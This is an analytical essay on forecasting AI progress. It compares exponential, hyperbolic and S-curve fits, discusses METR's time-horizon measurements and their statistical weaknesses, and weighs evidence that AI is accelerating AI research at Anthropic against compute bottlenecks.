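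With four models a year, scatter of half a doubling and a record long enough to fix the early growth rate, the expected odds are about 34 to 1 against a midpoint today, about 3 to 1 against one four months from now, and only 1.4 to 1 against one eight months from now. Next year, the same odds will apply to dates one year later. The forecaster can therefore always say that the midpoint is eight months away, and the data will be only weak evidence against her.

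Beyond that point her answer comes almost entirely from her prior. New data rule out the dates that have passed but barely change the relative odds of the later ones. If her prior gives the midpoint a constant chance, say one third, of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, her expected wait hardly changes. If her prior instead assumes that a trend is likely to last longer the longer it has already lasted, her expected wait grows as the trend continues. Two people with different priors could therefore agree on the S-curve and all the data, and still expect the plateau at very different times.

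In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) trace the same weakness to damping, the force that slows growth. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about the later damping. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point couldn't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

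The logistic formula avoids the problem only in principle. Its damping begins very gently from the start, so three perfect measurements are enough to work out the whole curve. With noise, though, the early damping is too small to measure well, and real damping may follow another formula. Sandberg and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient formula then produces only spurious certainty. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range for the ceiling with simulated data from the early and middle stages of growth, even though the logistic formula was correct.

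Fitted midpoints also tend to fall close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to the case numbers as they came in. The estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived, and after that the estimates became reliable. Their real-world example is peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production rose, though not all of them used S-curves.

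The simulated epidemic eventually slowed, so a receding midpoint estimate doesn't rule out a plateau. The estimate can recede when growth is exponential, or when it follows an S-curve that hasn't yet reached its midpoint. An estimated midpoint near the end of the record is only weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues estimated a midpoint of June 2025 from data that ended that November, and they acknowledge that the data alone cannot exclude either shape.

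### What can settle

The table sets each real trend against the model a forecaster brings to it. The last row shows a forecaster with the right formula.

| Real trend | Committed model | What drifts | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, a + bt + ct² | Exponential, fitted to the whole record | Estimated growth rate, up by c each year | Straight-line form |
| Exponential | Hyperbolic, q fixed, matched to today's growth rate | Singularity date, a year later each year | Wait of 1/(q·g) years |
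| Exponential | Hyperbolic, q estimated | q, towards zero, and the date, ever further away | Belief in some singularity, if q must be positive |
| Exponential | S-curve | Midpoint and ceiling | Early growth rate and belief in a plateau |
| Slowing | Hyperbolic, q fixed, matched to today's growth rate | Singularity date, more than a year later each year | q and the hyperbolic form |
| Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic, with the true q | Nothing, once the data are plentiful | Singularity date |

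Every year, the forecaster expects a singularity in 2.4 years. The figure stays the same because the world is exponential, which he denies, but its stability may look like evidence that he is right. He would notice the problem if he wrote down the calendar date instead of the wait, because the date would move a year later each year. In a hyperbolic world, the date would stay fixed and the wait would shrink.

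In every row, the curve's shape stays stable only because the forecaster is committed to it, so its survival is not evidence for it. The shape has to be justified in another way, such as by a theory of how research works or a comparison with rival curves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. But Ord thinks a hyperbola that holds only briefly could still describe a very large rise in capability.

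Policy conclusions can stay the same while forecasts change, and they can also change too late. In the accelerating world, where b is 1 and c is 0.1, suppose a government wants to begin preparing three years before AI reaches a level 12 doublings above the start. The real trend reaches that level after 7.0 years. The exponential forecaster predicts year 10.1 when she has two years of data, 8.8 when she has four and 7.9 when she has six. Each revision is in the right direction but too small, so a government that relied on her would begin in year 5.2 and have 1.8 years to prepare instead of three.

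The hyperbolic forecaster in the exponential world has the opposite effect. A government that prepares whenever he forecasts a singularity less than three years away would prepare every year for one that never comes. Whether this does harm depends on what the preparations cost and whether they are also useful in an exponential world. If they are, he and a forecaster with the right model may recommend the same preparations and have no practical reason to settle their dispute.

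Something similar happened with population. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that keeping the population constant would require about half as many births as in 1960, or slightly more than two children per family. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula didn't, but von Foerster and his colleagues also urged society to find a way to limit births. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level. The advice to limit births never depended on the predicted singularity in 2026, because exponential growth couldn't have continued forever on a finite planet either.

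## Can the capability data tell the growth curves apart?

Real AI forecasters work from a shorter and noisier record than the invented forecasters did. The series they argue about most is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025. Analysts have since fitted straight lines, accelerating curves and an S-curve to data from much the same few dozen AI systems.

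### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. Where nobody produced a usable time, METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used such estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026. Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

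Each AI then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the task's length t:

ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The number α reflects the AI's overall ability, and β is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 1/2 the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = α/β. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the curve for OpenAI's GPT-5 passes 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes.

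This doesn't mean that GPT-5 can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance of success on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each AI's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of this analysis, found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Exponential growth fitted those early data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. As Nguyen and Fithian point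 out, the earlier steps don't force the horizons to grow exponentially, because release dates are used only in this last step.

### Four shapes through one record

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss let ability follow four paths over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling.

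Moss scored each path by adding up the log-probabilities it gave to results left out of the fit. The best and worst scores were at most about 6 points apart, and he concluded that all four paths fit equally well. A 6-point gap would mean odds of about 400 to 1 if every attempt were independent evidence, but Nguyen and Fithian found that attempts in METR's data were not independent. When an AI repeated a task, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if they were independent.

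The curves' forecasts differ far more than their fits. The table gives Moss's mean dates for a 50% horizon, with 95% credible intervals. He chose the 125-year horizon because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it in its model as the point at which AI could automate coding.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
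| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three mean dates fall within 10 months of each other for a one-month horizon and within 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. Each doubling takes a little over four months on the straight line, and the average is less than two and a half months on the quadratic. The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss says, because he treats the human times as exactly known.

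Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so someone who expected a singularity in 2035 before seeing the data would still expect it then afterward.

The power law can model growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and Moss found no support for the slower version. Gradual slowing of this kind therefore looks unlikely. The data don't count against a ceiling, though, because the S-curve fitted them as well as the other curves did.

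A METR researcher objected that the record goes back to 2019 and that most of the alternative shapes would fit the early years badly. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data and found that the scores then differed by only about 3 points. None of his smooth curves fit the older systems well, because the trend has a visible kink in 2024.

### One bend or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examines that kink in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It tested eight curves on four measures of capability: the logarithm of METR's horizon, Epoch's own index combining many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, which gives an AI five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

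Epoch's test resembles the forecaster's job. Epoch fitted each curve to an early stretch of data, measured its errors on later releases, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the following six months. Moss's score instead measures how well a curve fills a gap in the record, with data on both sides.

On every measure except WeirdML, Epoch found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. A pair of straight lines predicted best on those three measures, one for *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all other AIs. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. WeirdML showed no speed-up, but it has only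 about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

The apparent disagreement between Moss and Epoch about acceleration comes mostly from the different periods their data cover. Moss's main dataset begins at about the time of the kink, and a straight line fits it as well as a curve does. Epoch's includes more of the slower period before the kink. We would expect both results if the trend bent once and then continued in a straight line.

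In the growth law, a better training method could cause a single bend by raising the constant k, which would raise the growth rate once. A feedback loop, with returns to research above 1, would keep raising it. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in early 2024, before OpenAI released the first one that September. None of Epoch's eight curves approaches a ceiling, so the test could not have favoured a plateau, however well one fitted the data.

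The faster pace may also be temporary. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put recent growth at tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly expanding *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result, and could not keep expanding it so fast once it took up a large share of their computing budget. Someone who accepts this argument can agree with Epoch about every past data point and still expect growth to slow.

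### An S-curve measured in minutes

Ge, Bastani and Bastani drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. Their S-curve, which has its midpoint on 6 June 2025, fits the measured horizons much better than METR's exponential does. Its typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for the exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

The unit of error accounts for much of the difference. METR chose its line to minimise error in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise error in minutes, then compared it with METR's line in minutes. Suppose a curve puts GPT-5's horizon 20% too high. That 27-minute error adds about 750 to the sum of squared errors. Suppose the curve also puts the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at 20 seconds instead of 2. That is ten times too high, but the error is only 0.3 minutes and adds 0.09. Measured in doublings, the GPT-2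 error is the larger one, with a squared error of 11 compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.

A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems. Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short stretch, and an S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so this procedure tends to put the midpoint near the end of the record.

Fitting the horizons by least squares in minutes gives the best fit in the KL sense only if every horizon has the same uncertainty in minutes, which can't be right when GPT-2's horizon is a few seconds. Thomas Kwa, a co-author of the original study, wrote for METR in January 2026 that the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Such errors have a constant size on a logarithmic scale, which favours METR's choice. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because the curves were fitted by minimising different losses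 and they tested theirs on the data they fitted it to.

Their single S-curve has since had a harder test. The longest horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, with OpenAI's o3, and 1 hour 50 minutes in July, with xAI's Grok 4. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so a midpoint in early June implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours and so included the S-curve's ceiling of three and a half hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is well above the ceiling. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, which makes the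 comparison less clean, but the gap is large and this S-curve has almost certainly failed.

The data don't rule out S-curves with a later midpoint, and Ge and colleagues give a reason to expect such a curve. They treat the horizon as the product of a base ability and a reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. When technologies multiply, their growth rates add, so each one that levels off removes its contribution to overall growth. Progress stops when the last one levels off, unless someone has found another.

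In this version, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so later measurements have only begun to test it. In their view, one can judge only from knowledge of the field whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive. From the same fitted curve, a forecaster can project a continued exponential if they expect more such advances, or a plateau if they expect none.

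### A ruler with uneven marks

All these fits assume that each doubling of the horizon is an equal improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by changing how METR relates a task's difficulty for an AI to the logarithm of the time it takes people. They fitted a flexible curve where METR uses a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise.

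They checked their version by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, and most of the gain was among AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two versions are almost the same.

They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The speed-up since 2024 appears in the ability scores too, so the flat stretch doesn't explain it away. But because of the flat stretch, METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of the task lengths on its axis.

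The shape of the horizon's growth curve depends on how difficulty rises with task length. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has a horizon of eight hours and its ability rises by exactly one unit a year. If each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, the horizon doubles every year, and a chart with a logarithmic axis shows a straight line. If the first doubling adds one unit and each later one adds 10% less than the one before, the doublings take 1 year, 0.9 years, 0.81 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years, so the horizon goes to infinity while ability rises by ten units. If each doubling instead adds 10% more difficulty than the last, the horizon doubles only 7.3 times in those ten years, and the chart seems to show progress slowing.

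Kwa gives an argument close to the shrinking case. Kwa thinks there is a good case that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. If so, the horizon must at some point outgrow any exponential. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa notes that there is little data on this parameter and that changing it can move the forecast date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

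Such a singularity would be a property of the time-horizon metric, though, and would not by itself imply that software efficiency was growing hyperbolically or that returns to research were above 1. An AI with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks could still improve at a steady pace.

To say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, one needs a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of heating. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI capability. Stretching the axis in the right places can make a rising series straight, so people who disagree about whether a trend is straight or curved are partly disagreeing about which axis to use.

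The point applies to METR's own axis. *How to game the METR plot*, which the LessWrong user shash42 posted in December 2025, argues that ordinary gains in accuracy become an exponential trend largely because of the assumed formula. Imagine a test whose tasks range from one minute to about 17 hours, which is ten doublings, with an equal number of tasks in each doubling. If an AI solves every task up to some length and none beyond it, each extra ten percentage points on the test doubles its horizon. A steady climb in its score from 50% to 60% to 70% is then exponential growth in its horizon. The climb would still be a finding about AI, as Nguyen and Fithian's remark about release dates implies, but whether to call it linear or exponential depends on whether the axis shows score or horizon.

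Errors in the human times can also bend the trend if they change with task length. An error that makes every task look twice as long only moves the whole line up by one doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and small samples, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

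METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, because strong people finish sooner, and the real trend would be steeper than the measured one. Kwa relays a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

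### Longer tasks and messier work

By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series and found that some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks were overdue, but Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that in this range difficulty may not keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time. A change of pace beyond 30 hours could therefore come from the AIs or from the new tasks.

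AIs did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may be why coding and mathematics have advanced fastest. Epoch gives the same reason for doubting that the acceleration it found is general.

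In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the benchmark trend is misleading even for software companies. He compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. Since METR hadn't measured all the relevant systems, he estimated their METR horizons from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same AIs. For the most capable AI available on 1 September, his method gave 26.7 hours, which he compares with internal horizons that work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

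METR would expect some gap. It warns on its page that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that its human completion times are closer to a newcomer's than to an experienced employee's, and that AIs do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. According to Kwa, horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If horizons for internal work and the benchmark both grew tenfold a year, the pace given in *METR Time Horizons*, a 33-fold gap would put internal work a year and a half behind the benchmark on the same exponential.

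So Naam's claim about growth matters more than his claim about the level. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict, and concludes that the gap is widening. If the gap kept widening, it would be a serious problem for anyone who forecasts automated research from METR's chart. But the benchmark trend implies only about one doubling in four months. If the internal figures are uncertain by a factor of two, as METR's have typically been, a four-month shortfall is weak evidence of a widening gap.

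Naam answers the objections that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The second objection is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The third could affect the growth rate as well as the level. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an AI needs to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible at every length, no AI can have an 80% horizon, however capable it is. Kwa made the same point about benchmarks, where a few broken tasks would reduce every AI's 99% horizon to zero. A 50% horizon would be much less sensitive to impossible tasks, so comparing the two companies' internal trends at 50% would help check Naam's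 conclusion.

### What the record has ruled out so far

Progress on checkable software tasks clearly did not level off in 2025, and it has fairly clearly been faster since 2024 than before. A forecaster who insisted on one exponential would have started with METR's seven-month doubling time and moved to 4.3 months with Moss's straight-line fit, a rise from 1.7 to 2.8 doublings a year. The two figures come from different periods and task suites, so comparing them exaggerates how cleanly the slope has risen, and one bend in 2024 could account for most of the change. Even so, a single unbroken exponential since 2019 is no longer a good description.

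Predictions about whether the new line will stay straight still depend mostly on priors. In Moss's fits, the straight path reaches a one-month horizon no earlier than March 2028 in most simulations, while the quadratic's mean date is November 2027. An AI with a one-month horizon in 2027 would therefore be good evidence against the straight line, if METR could measure the horizon precisely enough. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than 15 months of progress at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, and the mean dates for the two paths are only 10 months apart. The curves also separate in the range where tasks are scarcest and human times are least certain. For now, more long tasks with measured human times would help settle the dispute more than another year of releases scored on poor tasks.

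Plateaus and singularities are harder still to rule out, because they could always come after the data end. Even if we could measure the horizon perfectly, we still wouldn't know the returns to research. The horizon can rise because AIs are helping with research, but also because developers use more computing power for training and for each answer, and the chart shows only the combined effect.

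## Can the same speed-up in AI research be explained by different causes?

To divide the rise in time horizons among its causes, a forecaster has to assume something about at least one of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that progress in a given year is

αx + βz

where x is growth in computing power and z is growth in AI research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. (The α and β here are only weights, and this β is not the one in the growth law.) So far x and z have both been 1 and progress has been 2. The weights must therefore add up to 2, and the record contains no other information about them.

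The labour camp believes that computing power matters little, so it fixes α at 0.4 and infers that β is 1.6. The compute camp fixes α at 1.6 and infers that β is 0.4. Both pairs of values fit the record perfectly, and they would still fit it after a century if x and z kept rising and falling together. But if x halves while z stays the same, perhaps because of a chip shortage, the labour camp predicts progress of 1.8 and the compute camp predicts 1.2.

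The two camps' predictions differ by 1.2 times the difference between x and z. Suppose one camp is right and yearly progress scatters around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.3. If x is half of z for two years, the expected odds in favour of the right camp are about 55 to 1. If x is only a tenth below z, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 38 years.

Now suppose both camps are wrong, and the true values of α and β are both 1. When x halves, progress falls to 1.5, but the productivity of research labour doesn't change. Each camp keeps its own α and adjusts β to fit the new data. The labour camp lowers β to 1.3 and concludes that research labour has become less productive, while the compute camp raises β to 0.7 and concludes that research labour has become more productive, perhaps because AI systems are now better researchers.

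### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on this question comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and that METR takes no payment for such work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and talked to researchers who could explain the data. METR did not ask to try the models itself. Unreleased models matter because a company can use a new model in its own research well before selling it, so launch dates lag behind progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and looked at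 staffing data and employee surveys.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. (Reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to an earlier speed-up, arrived within that baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain this one.)

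The main public evidence for a speed-up is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. According to Brinsa, scores on it have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there is hardly a speed-up to explain. As with time horizons, the apparent pace depends on the scale used to measure it.

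The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent speed-up is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was more confident in ruling out one cause, faster growth in training compute. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI has added 0.8 times the old pace and everything else has added 0.2 times. With the same share, AI has added 0.24 times the old pace if the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old one, and 1.6 times if it has tripled.

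The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In July, METR (2026) had pointed out that crediting progress to AI also requires estimating how much human researchers and training compute contributed.

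Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even full publication might not settle the question. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

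Whether the speed-up is attributed to AI matters in practice, because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause of the difference. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

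Two people could agree on the speed and still disagree about whether Anthropic has met the second part. The speed-up is also close to the required factor of two. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

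### How each side reads the doubling

Cotra expects feedback, and she works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. AI capability depends on training compute and software. If training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have more than doubled in speed, and she puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3. Those figures follow if software supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. At one half, software contributed 0.5 of each unit of progress and must now contribute 1.5 for the total to reach 2, a threefold increase. She then uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

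Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the *Cobb–Douglas* form, in which research effort is a product of powers of its inputs. If experiment compute K and labour L are equally important, effort is K^½ · L^½. With K fixed, a two- to threefold increase in effort requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a factor of about 10, and notes that Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 in informal polls. METR treated these emoji polls as very loose evidence.

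The invented camps would also disagree about how much AI was helping. If progress doubled from 2 to 4 while x stayed at 1, the labour camp would infer that research labour was growing 2.25 times as fast as before, while the compute camp would infer that it was growing six times as fast. The compute camp has to infer a larger boost because it gives each unit of labour less weight. A good independent measure of the boost would therefore help decide between them.

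Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the gain in research output from the amount of code written. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and the rest of a researcher's job are equally important and combine in Cobb–Douglas form, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research output. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Under Cotra's method, a factor of 2.8 would make the overall pace 1.3 to 1.5 times what it was. Kwa's figure is for an earlier quarter and for coding agents only, so it doesn't contradict hers, but it suggests that the match between her estimate and the polls could be a coincidence.

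In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) also expects feedback. He emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell how closely METR examined each one. He and Cotra both say that a naive extrapolation gives drastic change within about a year, and the assessment led many people to shorten their forecasts.

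Someone who expects bottlenecks can accept the doubling and explain it as a one-off. Before METR's assessment, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for the jump in scores with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, including a fluke, catching up with rivals and a one-time increase in computing power. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also found that they made a lasting change in the trend more plausible, although Anthropic's relatively slow progress just before late 2025 may exaggerate the change.

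A sceptic could agree that AI caused the whole speed-up and still expect it to fade. Under the growth law, a one-time increase in research effort raises the pace only temporarily. Suppose research effort doubles every year and λ is 1, and then a new tool doubles effort once more overnight. The pace doubles that day, but finding new ideas then gets harder at a faster rate, so the pace falls to 1.33 times normal after a year and 1.14 times after two. It averages 1.58 times normal over the first year, which is inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

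If AI instead makes research effort grow twice as fast from then on, the pace climbs to 1.6 times normal after a year and eventually settles at double. The average over the first year is only 1.32 times normal, so the lasting change looks smaller at first than the temporary one. A forecaster can't tell from one year's average which is happening. She would have to work out whether the pace rose or fell within the year, with only a handful of models' scores to go on.

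### Can research labour replace computing power?

The growth law can also be used to estimate the returns to research, r. If efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If research input doubles every year, r is 1.58, and if it quadruples, r is 0.79. The computing power researchers use has grown faster than their number, so a forecaster who counts only researchers as input may get a value above 1, while one who also counts computing power may get a value below 1 from the same efficiency data.

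Efficiency is hard to measure. Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. In his simulations, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24%.

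Even a reliable estimate of r above 1 would not be enough to predict an intelligence explosion if progress requires experiments that labour cannot replace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds experiment compute to the growth law. AI systems can multiply the supply of labour, but the number of chips stays fixed. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per unit of labour.

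When σ is above 1, labour can replace enough compute that the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. At σ = 1, research effort is Cobb–Douglas. If compute has the exponent γ (gamma), a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by only about (1−γ)%, so r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

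The table gives examples in which labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Labour needed to double research effort | Labour needed to triple it | Most that labour alone can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | r above 1 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times | No limit |
| 1 | r above 2 | 4 times | 9 times | No limit |
| 0.7 | Ideas get easier to find | 5.4 times | 26 times | 5 times the effort |
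| 0.5 | Ideas get easier to find | Never quite possible | Impossible | 2 times the effort |

A doubling of research effort is weak evidence about which of the first three rows is right. It requires 3.3 to 5.4 times as much labour, depending on the row, and estimates of AI's help at Anthropic run from Kwa's 2.8 to the staff's 12, a range that covers all three. If σ is 0.7, though, adding labour could never raise effort beyond five times its starting level. A company could therefore see a real doubling with no obvious bottleneck and still be approaching one.

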